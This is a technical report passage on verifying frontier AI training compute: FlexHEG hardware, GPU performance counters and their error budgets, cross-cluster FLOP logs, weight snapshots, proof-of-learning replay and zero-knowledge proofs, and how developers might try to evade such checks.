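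The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants totalling $4.1 million. Amodo Design was to receive about $1.2 million, Earendil $1.3 million for two projects on security layers and standards, and TamperSec $461,000. The University of Southern California was to receive $512,000, and other universities were to receive smaller grants. Longview expected to award another $2 million to $10 million through its 2025 call. Its priorities included enclosures that fit leading NVIDIA GPUs, attempts to break existing security features and an organisation dedicated to building FlexHEG.

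Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major third-party programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Even if every planned grant were paid, the two funding rounds would total about $6 million to $14 million, spread over many separate projects.

### How long deployment would take

Published estimates range from one year to almost eight, largely because they cover different things.

| Route | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
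|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 1–3 years | Adapting existing methods so that data centres can use them |
| Firmware update or added components | 2–4 years | A FlexHEG system, if it proves easy to integrate |
| CNAS security module | 18 months to 4 years | Development by leading chip companies |
| FlexHEG built into accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years | Development, and replacement of older chips at the frontier |

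Petrie and Aarne reach the last figure by adding two periods. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading accelerator designs. Then, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI, they allow 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the previous generation uncompetitive for frontier work.

The CNAS estimate covers only the first period, so the two reports' estimates differ less than they appear to. Adding the same replacement time to the CNAS figure gives 4.2 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, built-in FlexHEG hardware would displace older chips at the frontier between about September 2030 and the end of 2034. It would therefore miss Petrie and Aarne's 2027 target, which is why they emphasize network cards and enclosures that could be added to existing machines.

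The replacement estimate also assumes that computing capacity keeps growing quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite growth of about 2.3 times a year in the installed computing power of NVIDIA chips. At that pace, chips in use at the start would make up about 11 percent of the total after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9 years. If growth slowed, the original chips would remain important for longer.

Chips that are too old for the frontier can still exceed a fixed legal threshold. For example, 10,000 H100s can pass the EU's threshold in about a month. A regulator enforcing that threshold would therefore have to retrofit older chips or track them by other means until their owners retired them.

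## Counting operations on the chip

Before a processor can sign a claim about how much computing a chip has done, the chip's operations have to be counted. Logging every operation is impractical, since an H100 can perform almost 10^15 of them per second. However, accelerators have performance counters, small circuits that record how often parts of the chip are busy. Programmers use these readings to find out why software runs slowly. With a few assumptions, the readings also give an estimate of how many operations the chip performed.

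### What the existing counters register

An NVIDIA GPU does its arithmetic in streaming multiprocessors. Each one contains tensor cores, which multiply blocks of matrices, and separate circuits for ordinary arithmetic. A program called Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads the GPU's counters and reports most of them as percentages. The table follows the definitions in NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the DCGM manual.

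| Reading | What it registers | Value for counting FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics engine activity | Share of time in which any graphics or compute engine was busy | Shows only that the chip was in use |
| Multiprocessor activity | Share of time in which a multiprocessor had at least one group of threads to run | Overstates arithmetic, because threads waiting for data count as active |
| Tensor activity | Share of clock cycles in which the tensor pipeline was active | The best starting point for AI workloads |
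| FP64, FP32 and FP16 activity | Share of cycles in which the circuits for each precision were active | Covers arithmetic outside the tensor cores, though the FP32 reading includes integer work |
| Memory activity | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory | Indirect evidence |
| NVLink and PCIe traffic | Bytes sent and received per second | Indirect evidence |

A tensor activity of 20 percent could mean that every multiprocessor was working at a fifth of its capacity, or that a fifth of them were working at full capacity. The total arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the ambiguity does not affect a FLOP count.

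Other manufacturers define their readings differently. *DCGM Metrics*, documentation for the cluster-management toolkit Omnia, describes an AMD reading as the utilisation of the GPU's compute units over the sampling interval. This seems closer to multiprocessor activity than to tensor activity, so a regulator would need a separate conversion for AMD's chips.

### How often software reads them, and who is in control

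DCGM reports once a second by default and can report up to ten times a second. Each value is an average over the interval, so a burst of work between two reports still affects the result. In NVIDIA's example, tensor activity was 53 percent in the second when a test began and about 93 percent in each full second afterwards.

Some GPUs cannot collect every reading at once. NVIDIA's T4 can record tensor and FP32 activity together, but it must record FP16 activity separately. To cover all three, DCGM switches between the groups and estimates each average from samples. If a user requests reports too frequently, some come back as zero.

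With another interface, a program takes one snapshot before a piece of work and one after it, and NVIDIA's library calculates the activity in between. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher et al., 2026) describes using this method to monitor GPUs in production for four weeks, with one reading a minute. The snapshots must be at least 100 milliseconds apart, which is not a problem when measuring a training run that lasts weeks.

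The machine's administrator controls all of this. Reading the counters requires administrator rights by default, and NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* explains how an administrator can give other users access. An administrator can also pause DCGM's collection with a single command, which affects every GPU DCGM monitors and leaves blank values in the record. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence has the same problem. Its agent runs on the owner's machine and collects its recurring readings from DCGM and related sources, according to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*.

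An owner can also falsify the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* warns that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters. In the simplest case, a program on the host could halve every value before sending it to the regulator. The chip's firmware would still be genuine and pass attestation.

### From activity to operations

The conversion uses the hardware formula for training compute, with the measured arithmetic activity, A, in place of utilisation:

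C = N × H × A × L

As before, N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each one and L is the time in seconds. Suppose 1,000 chips with a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s run for 30 days at 45 percent activity:

1,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.45 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP

This is an estimate of executed operations, including recomputation and padding. If the chips recomputed every activation, the algorithmic count would be about a quarter lower, at roughly 8.7 × 10^23.

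Developers usually calculate utilisation from the model's design, whereas activity is measured on the chip. A regulator could therefore use activity readings to check a total calculated from the model's design, provided the readings are genuine.

NVIDIA's manual includes a small test of the conversion. A program that generates a known load ran 16-bit matrix multiplications on an A100 at about 253 trillion FLOP/s, with tensor activity at about 93 percent. Multiplying that activity by the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s gives 290 trillion, about 15 percent too high. A clock running below its maximum speed could explain the difference, but the example does not include the clock speed. One ten-second test by the manufacturer cannot establish the error over a month of training. However, customers can run the same program, so an inspector could use it to calibrate the counters on a particular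 machine.

### An error budget

The next table shows how far each source of error could move the figure of 1.15 × 10^24. The sizes are illustrative.

| Source of error | Assumed case | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | No readings for 1 percent of the month | 1 percent too low |
| Clock speed | The clock averages 10 percent below the speed assumed in the peak figure | 11 percent too high |
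| Number formats | 8-bit arithmetic takes up 20 percent of the active time | 17 percent too low |
| Work outside the tensor cores | 5 percent of all operations | 5 percent too low |
| Sparse arithmetic | The analyst uses the peak speed for sparse arithmetic, but the work is not sparse | 100 percent too high |
| Idle issue slots | The analyst uses multiprocessor activity of 90 percent instead of tensor activity of 45 percent | 100 percent too high |

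**Sampling.** Averaging over a month nearly eliminates random error. If software took one instantaneous reading per minute, and readings typically varied by 20 percentage points around their average, 43,200 independent readings over 30 days would reduce the error in one chip's average to about 0.1 percentage points. Missing data is a bigger problem, because pausing the readings for 7.2 hours omits 1 percent of the month, and an owner could pause them during the busiest hours.

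Activity is a share of clock cycles, so converting it to a number of operations requires the clock speed. That speed varies because GPUs slow their clocks when they reach power or temperature limits. Counting active cycles, or recording the clock speed with each reading, would remove the error this variation causes.

**Number formats.** NVIDIA's tensor activity reading combines floating-point and integer instructions. Since 8-bit arithmetic is about twice as fast on an H100, 45 percent activity in the example could represent anything from 1.15 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^24 operations. An accurate meter would need to count each format separately. It would also need to count arithmetic outside the tensor cores, although this is a smaller gap. In their study of GPU telemetry, Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which matrix multiplication accounted for over 90 percent of the floating-point operations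 in large language models.

**Sparse arithmetic.** Recent tensor cores can skip half of the multiplications when two of every four weights are zero. NVIDIA advertises a doubled peak speed for this case. An analyst who applied that speed to dense arithmetic would double the estimated operation count. When a developer uses sparse arithmetic, the counting rule has to specify whether to include the skipped multiplications.

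A multiprocessor can start new instructions at regular intervals, called issue slots, but leaves some of them empty while it waits for data. The multiprocessor activity metric counts this waiting time as active. Tensor activity is a much better measure of arithmetic, though it can still include work on the padding added to awkwardly sized matrices.

An analyst can avoid the last two errors in the table by choosing the right inputs. The first four would still leave the true total between about 1.04 × 10^24 and 1.47 × 10^24, or from 10 percent below the estimate to 28 percent above it. This range is just within the European Commission's 30 percent margin. If the meter also recorded clock speed and number format, the remaining error would be about 6 percent.

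The budget assumes that the software interprets the counters correctly, but it may not. In a 2024 forum thread, *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*, a user reported an impossible value on a partitioned A100. Another thread, *What is the different between “SM: Pipe Tc Cycles Active” ...*, concerns two readings in NVIDIA's Nsight Compute profiler, one for a "Tensor Core" pipeline and one for a "Tensor" pipeline. Both pipelines execute matrix instructions, so a formula based on only one of them could miss a large part of the work. Engineers would therefore have to check the conversion again for every new generation of chips.

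### Counters in confidential-computing mode

Full confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, so a developer that uses this mode to protect its model cannot currently use the counters to support its claims. ACM Queue, a computing magazine, reports that the hardware enforces this on the H100, so a firmware update might not be able to restore the counters.

The development mode allows profiling, but a GPU started in this mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for Hopper and Blackwell. Profiling tools are also unavailable in Hopper's eight-GPU protected mode. In both generations, confidential computing disables the standard functions for timing work on the GPU, although NVIDIA says a future release might restore them.

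NVIDIA disables the counters to keep detailed readings from attackers, but a regulator does not need readings ten times a second. A governance counter could run continuously inside the chip and release one signed total a day, which would reveal much less. The daily total would still show roughly how heavily the developer used the chip, so the regulator would have to treat it as confidential commercial information.

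### Precision and trust

A precise count is not trustworthy if the chip's owner can alter it. Suppose a developer uses 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A sealed counter with an error of up to 20 percent would show at least 1.04 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold. A perfectly accurate counter that the owner can rewrite might show 5 × 10^24. A regulator that distrusts the owner should prefer the sealed counter, and improve its precision later if many developers report totals close to the threshold.

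Petrie and Aarne propose two tests for whether to trust a reading: whether the measurement takes place inside the secure enclosure, and how far it relies on components that are vulnerable to attack or hard to audit. Designers have three main ways to meet these tests.

| Design | What it would count | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted counters | Active cycles or operations, using circuits already in the chip | Cheapest and probably quickest | Depends on proprietary firmware and on circuits built for debugging |
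| Separate processor | Programs sent to the accelerator, or its counter readings | Outsiders can audit the processor | It must see everything, and one successful attack defeats it |
| Metering in the arithmetic logic | Work in many small parts of the chip | Hard to bypass on a large scale | Needs new chips |

**Adapting the existing counters.** New firmware could read the counters inside the chip, add the results to a stored total and sign the total with the chip's attestation key. The host would only forward the signed message. The firmware would have to preserve the total across restarts and include a random number from the regulator in each message, as in attestation.

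A 64-bit counter that recorded individual operations would overflow and restart from zero after about 5.2 hours at an H100's peak speed. Counting in units of a billion operations would solve this.

Secure boot would stop the owner from loading different firmware by ordinary means, but it would not stop someone who could attack the chip physically. Ansari considers this design the weakest of the three against an adversary. A RAND study that Ansari cites suggests adding logic that limits the counter to a maximum value set by a licence. The counter would then be used to enforce the licence, and a false reading could stop legitimate work.

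A separate guarantee processor could collect the counter readings so that the host could not change them on the way. This would still depend on the accelerator producing correct readings.

The processor could also monitor the kernels, the small programs that the CPU sends to the GPU. Multiplying an m by k matrix by a k by n matrix takes about 2 × m × k × n operations, so the processor could calculate the number of operations from the dimensions of the matrices. This method avoids assumptions about clock speed, and the kernel's code shows which number format it uses.

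Counting a kernel's operations is simple only when the kernel comes from a known library. A developer can write a custom kernel that repeats a calculation until the data meets some condition, and the processor could not always predict the number of repetitions. It might have to accept only approved kernels, which would restrict researchers, or check its estimate against the hardware counters. Petrie and Aarne add that monitoring kernels is useful only if the verifier trusts the accelerator to execute the instructions it receives. Combining kernel monitoring with hardware counters and power readings would help, because a cheat would have to falsify all three consistently.

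**Building meters into the arithmetic logic.** Ansari describes James Petrie's proposal to spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each guarding some essential logic. Each block would hold an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Ten thousand blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion.

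An attacker would have to disable many blocks to gain much from the chip, but the blocks would be physically exposed across its surface, with no single protective boundary around them. Petrie designed the blocks to limit use, so a version that reports use would also need a circuit to add up their counts and sign the total. That circuit would be an obvious target for an attacker who wanted to falsify the total without touching the blocks.

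Ansari recommends adapted counters in the near term for domestic regulation where providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors where the stakes are higher. This order is sensible as long as regulators do not expect the counters to stop someone determined to cheat. The counters also need a way to work in confidential mode, or regulators would be asking developers to give up a security feature to be measured.

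### Inferring activity from timing and memory

Monfared and colleagues, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to do without trusted counters. In their study, a verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes. Other work on the chip competes for the same circuits or memory, which delays the answer. They built four kinds of puzzle.

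| Puzzle | What the GPU must do | Resource it tests | Hardware in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Find an input whose hash falls below a target | Memory and general arithmetic | T4 |
| Repeated squaring | Square a large number many times, where each step needs the previous result | General arithmetic | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply random matrices until a hash of the result falls below a target | Tensor cores | H100 |
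| Memory residency | Compute a hash that depends on random data stored in GPU memory | Memory capacity | H100 |

The matrix puzzle comes closest to measuring AI work. Its matrices had 32,768 rows and columns, so one multiplication takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP, or 0.07 seconds at the H100's peak speed. The verifier multiplies the matrices by a random vector and compares the results, which catches a wrong answer at least half the time without repeating the full multiplication. After the five rounds used in the study, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing. Because of rounding, a correct floating-point answer can differ slightly from the expected one, so the verifier has to allow a small tolerance.

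For the residency test, the researchers placed 60 gigabytes of random data in an H100's memory and asked for a fresh hash at unpredictable times. Across 550 tests, answers took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's ordinary memory. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too large to share the GPU's memory with the test data, so part of that data spilled over into the server's memory and clearly delayed the answers. The other three puzzles also slowed down when language models ran alongside them, usually more with larger models.

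These results show that the puzzles respond to real workloads, but they do not provide a FLOP count. Chance also affects how long the search puzzles take. The average time for a hash search is 1/(R × p), where R is the number of attempts per second and p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. A hidden workload that takes half the GPU's capacity halves R and doubles the average time.

Individual times vary so much, however, that an average over n puzzles has a typical relative error of 1/√n. The study's guidelines suggest at least 20 puzzles, which gives an error of about 22 percent. That is enough to detect a GPU running at half speed, but detecting a 10 percent slowdown at two standard errors would take about 400 puzzles. Repeated squaring gives much steadier times because it involves no search.

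In ten-minute tests alongside language models, the three continuous puzzles noticeably increased power use, and the hash search and repeated squaring also slowed the models. The residency test barely affected power or speed because it ran only about once a minute, at random moments. But its data filled three quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU. A developer training a large model needs that memory, so the test would suit chips that are supposed to be idle or limited to small models.

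The researchers did not measure how often their methods would flag an honest owner or miss a dishonest one, and they left the choice of detection thresholds to future work. They also accept that an owner could pass a puzzle to another GPU of the same model. Small rounding differences can distinguish one GPU model from another, but not two H100s, so an undeclared H100 could answer the puzzles while the declared one trained an AI model. To rule this out, the declared chip would have to sign each answer, and the verifier would again have to trust the hardware.

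## Adding up the count across a cluster and tying it to a training run

Even a perfect counter on every chip would not show how much computation went into a particular model, because the same chips may also train other models and run inference for customers. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an owner who claims to use 80 percent of a data centre for inference and 20 percent for training, but uses all of it to train one model. An owner could also report one long run as several unrelated short ones.

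A regulator therefore has to trace which chips contributed to which model and check that the developer has described the training run accurately.

### Counting every operation that could have contributed

Petrie and Aarne's algorithm attributes to each piece of data all the operations that could have influenced it. These include the work of the chip that produced the data and the work of every chip that had sent data to that one, directly or through others. The interlock, through which everything entering or leaving an accelerator passes, keeps the record:

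1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then switches it on again. This prevents results from an earlier job from carrying over uncounted.
2. The interlock creates a new session identifier and sets the operation count for that session to zero. The count then rises as the accelerator works, based on hardware counters or another local method.
3. Before the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock sends its entire log. The log lists every session that could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
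4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are missing from its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | With a single tally | With a log |
|---|---|---|
| A computes | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
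| B receives the result and computes | B has 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000, total 3,000 |

The single tally counts A's first 2,000 operations twice. In training, chips exchange results at every step, so this error would grow quickly. Keeping the higher count works because a session's count never falls, so the highest count is the most recent.

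Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the identifier and at most 12 for the count, so a log covering a million sources takes about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. Sending 30 megabytes through an 800-gigabit network card would still take about 0.3 milliseconds, which is a long delay for a short message. They suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts for groups of chips.

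Crashes would make the log longer. If each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run had given all 16,000 chips a new identifier, the final log would have had about 7.5 million entries and taken up more than 200 megabytes.

Streamed output needs an extra rule because operations performed after the log has gone out can still influence the end of the message. The interlock therefore adds an allowance to the count in advance and stops the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it. It also holds back incoming data until the transfer ends, so that it cannot affect the output. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error does not build up, because the receiver keeps the highest value instead of adding the values. With an allowance of 10^15 operations on each of 100,000 chips, the total error would be at most 10^20, or 0.001 percent of the EU's threshold.

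When data leaves the cluster, the interlock can attach a signed certificate containing the full log. If someone later combines two pieces of data, the identifiers show where their histories overlap.

### How the total relates to legal definitions

The algorithm counts executed operations, so its result can differ from training compute as a law defines it. For example, if a company uses a model to answer customers for a month and then generates training data for a new model on the same chips without a reset, the month of inference counts towards the new model. A student model's count would also include the compute used to train its teacher, which the European Commission lets developers leave out. A regulator can use the detailed log to subtract particular sessions, but needs other evidence of what each session was for.

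Discarded work can cause the opposite error, an undercount. A chip that generates ten answers and sends only the best one reports the operations for all ten, since its count covers the whole session. But if all ten answers fail and the chip sends nothing, its work never enters another chip's log. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts at synthetic reasoning as a possible gap. This matters for the Commission's rule on private synthetic data because the rule includes rejected samples. A regulator could close the gap by requiring a final report from every chip, even those that sent nothing.

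### Data from outside the cluster

A developer could evade the count by saving a half-trained model, erasing the chips' memory and reloading it as if it were ordinary data. The interlocks therefore have to treat everything that arrives without a valid log as suspect. They record its size and hash, and one of three rules applies.

Under the first rule, an auditor examines the data and signs its hash. Auditors cannot read trillions of words, so they might check the sources of a random sample to confirm that people wrote it. The interlock's record must then match a signed hash.

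The alternative is an enforced delay. An auditor, or an entry in a public blockchain, proves that the data's hash existed a certain time ago, so the data cannot contain the results of more recent work. Petrie and Aarne imagine a system that stops every workload at 10^26 FLOP and delays outside data by three months. A developer would need ten workloads in sequence to reach 10^27 FLOP. Petrie and Aarne put the total delay at 30 months or more, although the nine gaps between ten workloads add up to 27 months. Much shorter delays could work against clusters that secretly train together, because they have to exchange results constantly. Even a few seconds might slow them enough, and an interlock with a large buffer could impose that delay itself.

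Small amounts of data, such as customers' questions, could enter without an explanation or a long delay, as long as the interlocks keep a running total. At one gigabyte a day, it would take almost three years to bring in a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each.

A delay only slows evasion, because the weights of a model trained on an undeclared cluster could still enter the declared cluster three months later with no operations recorded for them. An audit is safer for large files but takes much more work.

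### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

An operation count measures how much work a chip did but not what the work was for. Shavit's scheme uses the weights in a chip's memory to tie the chip to a particular training run. At random moments, the firmware pauses the chip, copies its share of the weights to the owner's storage and computes a hash of the copy. The firmware then stores the hash in memory that only it can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load different weights just before each snapshot.

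For each run, the developer keeps a training transcript containing the settings and random seed, the training data in order, and a series of checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved during training. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them.

In Shavit's main example, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, and inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end. If the limit is about 10^25 FLOP and the owner has 100,000 H100s, inspectors need to examine 771 chips a year to catch a run of twice the limit. Lowering the limit to GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP raises the number to about 24,300, because a smaller run can use fewer chips. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could apply a limit of 10^25 FLOP to ten million faster chips worldwide, compared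 with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

Snapshots could slow down a large cluster, since the other chips may have to wait while one chip copies its memory. At Shavit's rate, 100,000 chips would take 10,000 snapshots a day. Copying a full 80-gigabyte memory over PCIe takes at least 0.6 seconds, so the cluster could stand idle for 7 percent of the day or more. Copying only the weights would take less time. Taking snapshots a tenth as often would also reduce the idle time, but only 26 percent of chips would then have a snapshot from any given month, instead of 95 percent, so inspectors would have to examine almost four times as many chips.

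### Replaying samples of the run

A transcript is useful only if the inspector can tell whether it is genuine. Repeating the entire run would take as much computing power as the original, so the inspector repeats randomly chosen segments. For each segment, the inspector loads a checkpoint, trains it on the declared data with the declared settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The method comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a model they claimed to own.

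If a fraction f of the segments is false, the chance that s replays include at least one of them follows the same formula as the sampling of altered chips:

1 − (1 − f)^s

If 5 percent of segments are false and the inspector replays 60 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 95 percent. If 1 percent are false, the chance falls to 45 percent. The developer must commit to the transcript, for example by handing over its hashes, before learning which segments the inspector will choose.

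The number of replays does not depend on the length of the run, so saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed for checking. Sixty segments are 6 percent of a run divided into 1,000 segments, but only 0.6 percent of a run divided into 10,000. However, the developer has to store more checkpoints. A checkpoint of a model with 500 billion weights takes up at least a terabyte, so 10,000 of them would need 10 petabytes or more.

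Random replay works poorly when a developer needs to falsify only one segment. A developer could train a model secretly, then join the end of that run to the beginning of an innocent one. If the join is one segment in 1,000, replaying 60 random segments has only a 6 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors need a test that takes less compute, so that they can apply it to every segment.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses memorisation to check a developer's account of its training data. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. An inspector can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows this advantage on the data the developer says came just before it. The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained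 on about 8.8 billion tokens. Checking 1 percent of the data in each segment took 1.3 percent as much computation as the training.

The test exposed joined runs because the model showed no memorization of the segments declared before the join. It also caught an attempt to hide the join behind artificial checkpoints, made by averaging the weights on either side. To stop developers from choosing convenient starting weights or ordering the data to steer the model towards a chosen result, Choi and colleagues require a hash of the training data to help set the random seed, which determines both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of the data therefore changes both, and with them the rest of the training run.

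The memorisation test cannot find undeclared data, because the inspector has no copy to test. Replaying an affected segment reveals the addition, but a developer who adds a modest amount to a few segments may go undetected. This is a serious problem for a ban on particular data but matters less for a compute limit, because a small addition hardly changes the total.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for measuring compute. The model generates its own data during training, so nobody can fix that data in advance, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply. Their results also come mostly from one small model. The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models, but Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics without a proof of security.

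### Inflated claims and deceptive code

A developer who wants to hide a training run on declared chips has to explain what those chips were doing. One way is to exaggerate the compute used by an innocent job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this. The developer can report the same job several times, submit code containing useless calculations that the chips never performed, or declare inference whose answers it could predict with less compute.

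Inspectors can look for duplicate jobs and ask for intermediate results that a developer would have only after running the full model. Baker and colleagues consider useless calculations the hardest of the three to detect. A replay would reproduce the right output whether or not the original run included them, so inspectors would have to examine the code.

A developer can also cheat through the training program itself. The program might read finished weights hidden in the training data and copy them into the model, and a replay would then appear to succeed. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to split the program into separate functions for making predictions, calculating the adjustment to each weight and applying that adjustment. The inspector could run each function in isolation and replace the second with a trusted version. This would leave much less code to examine, although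 the divided program might run more slowly.

### Declared operations and random recomputation

A guarantee processor could check the work as it happens, without waiting for an inspector to replay it. The developer's software would describe each operation, its inputs and its outputs. Together, these descriptions form a compute graph, which shows how each piece of data came from earlier ones. The guarantee processor would recalculate randomly chosen parts of the results and compare them with the accelerator's output.

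The developer can supply the graph in advance if the program always follows the same steps. A mixture-of-experts model chooses which sub-networks to use as each token arrives, so its software has to declare operations as they happen. Petrie and Aarne consider automated checking of such graphs the most valuable research goal for FlexHEG, because it would protect secrets better than manual audits and be harder to fool than methods that guess a workload from its power use.

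Even a slow processor could catch widespread cheating by rechecking a random sample of operations. If it rechecks each operation with a probability of 0.5 percent, it has a 0.7 percent chance of missing all of 1,000 false results. When it compares results, it must allow for small rounding differences, and any hidden state inside the accelerator that affects the results would make recomputation difficult.

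Storage is a harder constraint. Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs ten kernels per second and that each kernel takes one kilobyte to describe, so the combined graph for 100,000 accelerators would grow by one gigabyte per second. The assumed kernel rate may be low, since an H100 can finish a large matrix multiplication in a fraction of a millisecond and could run thousands of kernels per second. No single device could hold the full graph of a large cluster for long, so the guarantee processors would have to share the analysis. The FLOP log avoids this problem because it replaces the graph with one number per session.

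### Arithmetic that does not repeat exactly

Replay and recomputation both depend on a calculation done honestly giving the same result twice, but on accelerators it often does not. A computer rounds after each floating-point addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Different GPU models use different orders, and the resulting differences grow over many training steps.

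One solution is to force identical results. *Verde* (2025) includes a library of operations that produce the same bits on different hardware. Several servers run the same job, and if they disagree, the protocol narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation. This repetition at least doubles the computing required, though *Verde* keeps the total below ten times that of the original job. The overhead is far too high for routine checks on frontier training.

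The other approach is to accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets an error limit for each type of operation and likewise traces a dispute to a single operation. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, the calculated adjustments to the weights, instead of the weights. It first measures how much gradients differ between honest runs on various GPUs, then rejects anything outside that range. It caught every attack tested, including one designed to stay within the permitted range while changing the model's behaviour. Proof-of-learning failed against that attack.

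Su and colleagues kept the false rejection rate below 0.5 percent when the training settings stayed the same. Even at 0.5 percent per replay, an honest developer would have a 26 percent chance of failing at least one of 60 checks, so a failed replay should lead to a closer examination before any penalty.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid differences between machines by replaying steps on the trainer's own hardware as training proceeds. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, together with hashes of the data and other training state. It signs these records in a chain, so changing an old entry breaks the later ones. The software replays about 1 percent of updates. It detected nearly all changes to the training data large enough to influence a model's behaviour. It also records updates in reinforcement learning, but does not yet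 cover work outside training, such as generating the model's attempts.

| System | Tested on | Reported cost | Main limitation for governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Post-training of language, image and diffusion models | 14.3 percent more computation | A dispute exposes the developer's data |
| Liu and Sharma | Language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters | Up to 19 percent more time and 11 percent more memory | The signing software runs on the trainer's machine |

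Both overheads are well above the 5 percent that Petrie and Aarne guessed would be tolerable under regulation. Liu and Sharma's main tests used only two GPUs, so they reveal little about the overhead across a frontier cluster. Liu and Sharma protect the signing software by disguising its code, and assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour. That may be enough for the scientific competitions they had in mind, but a company hiding a large run would have a strong reason to attack the software. The software would be safer on a guarantee processor.

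### Keeping the model secret during a replay

A replay needs the developer's code, data and weights, which are valuable trade secrets and could be even more sensitive between rival states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares their secrecy in some possible futures to that of nuclear weapon locations.

Shavit proposes using a trusted cluster that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript. It then loads the real files into the cluster, which checks that they match the hashes, replays the chosen segments and reports a pass or a fail.

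Such a cluster would need substantial capacity, since replaying 0.6 percent of a 100-day run on 100,000 chips takes 60,000 chip-days, or 60 days on 1,000 chips of the same type. Both sides would have to trust those chips, and the hardware would have to be able to reproduce the original calculations. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the work by having the developer repeat a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often, so that the inspector has to replay only a small part of that segment.

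Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic proofs that let anyone check that a calculation is correct without seeing its inputs, so they could in principle make the trusted cluster unnecessary. Shavit ruled them out in 2023 because producing them took too much computation to be practical for training. Liu and Sharma cite a system from 2025 that takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving one update of a 70-billion-parameter model would take almost two hours. Training on 15 trillion tokens, with 16.8 million tokens per update, takes about 900,000 updates, so proving them one after another would take roughly 200 years. Running the proofs in parallel would shorten that time but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

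Newer systems are faster partly because they prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs in 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and in 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These proofs cover an evaluation of the finished weights and leave out the backward pass and weight updates, so they can support a claim about how a model performs but not about how many operations its training took.

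The question of cost is not settled. In June 2026, Su and colleagues described proof systems as still too costly for routine training of large models. The same month, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang published a paper, cited by Liu and Sharma, arguing that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible.

### Chips that keep no records

All these methods start from a chip that keeps a log or a run that the developer declares. The rules on outside data may expose an undeclared cluster that sends results to a declared one, but an undeclared cluster that trains a model entirely by itself leaves no entry in anyone's log and no transcript to replay.

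Some known chips would also escape monitoring. Shavit found no simple way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so he would exempt a fraction of chips from taking snapshots. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Together, the exempt, older and hidden chips set a minimum size for the training runs that the system can reliably detect.

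## Checking the count from outside the chip

Every operation on a chip takes energy, and most data leaving a data centre travels over a cable. A verifier can therefore compare a reported FLOP count with measurements of power use and network traffic that do not come from the accelerator's own records. The owner can influence these measurements by choosing what the chips run, but cannot rewrite the readings of a sealed meter that belongs to the verifier.

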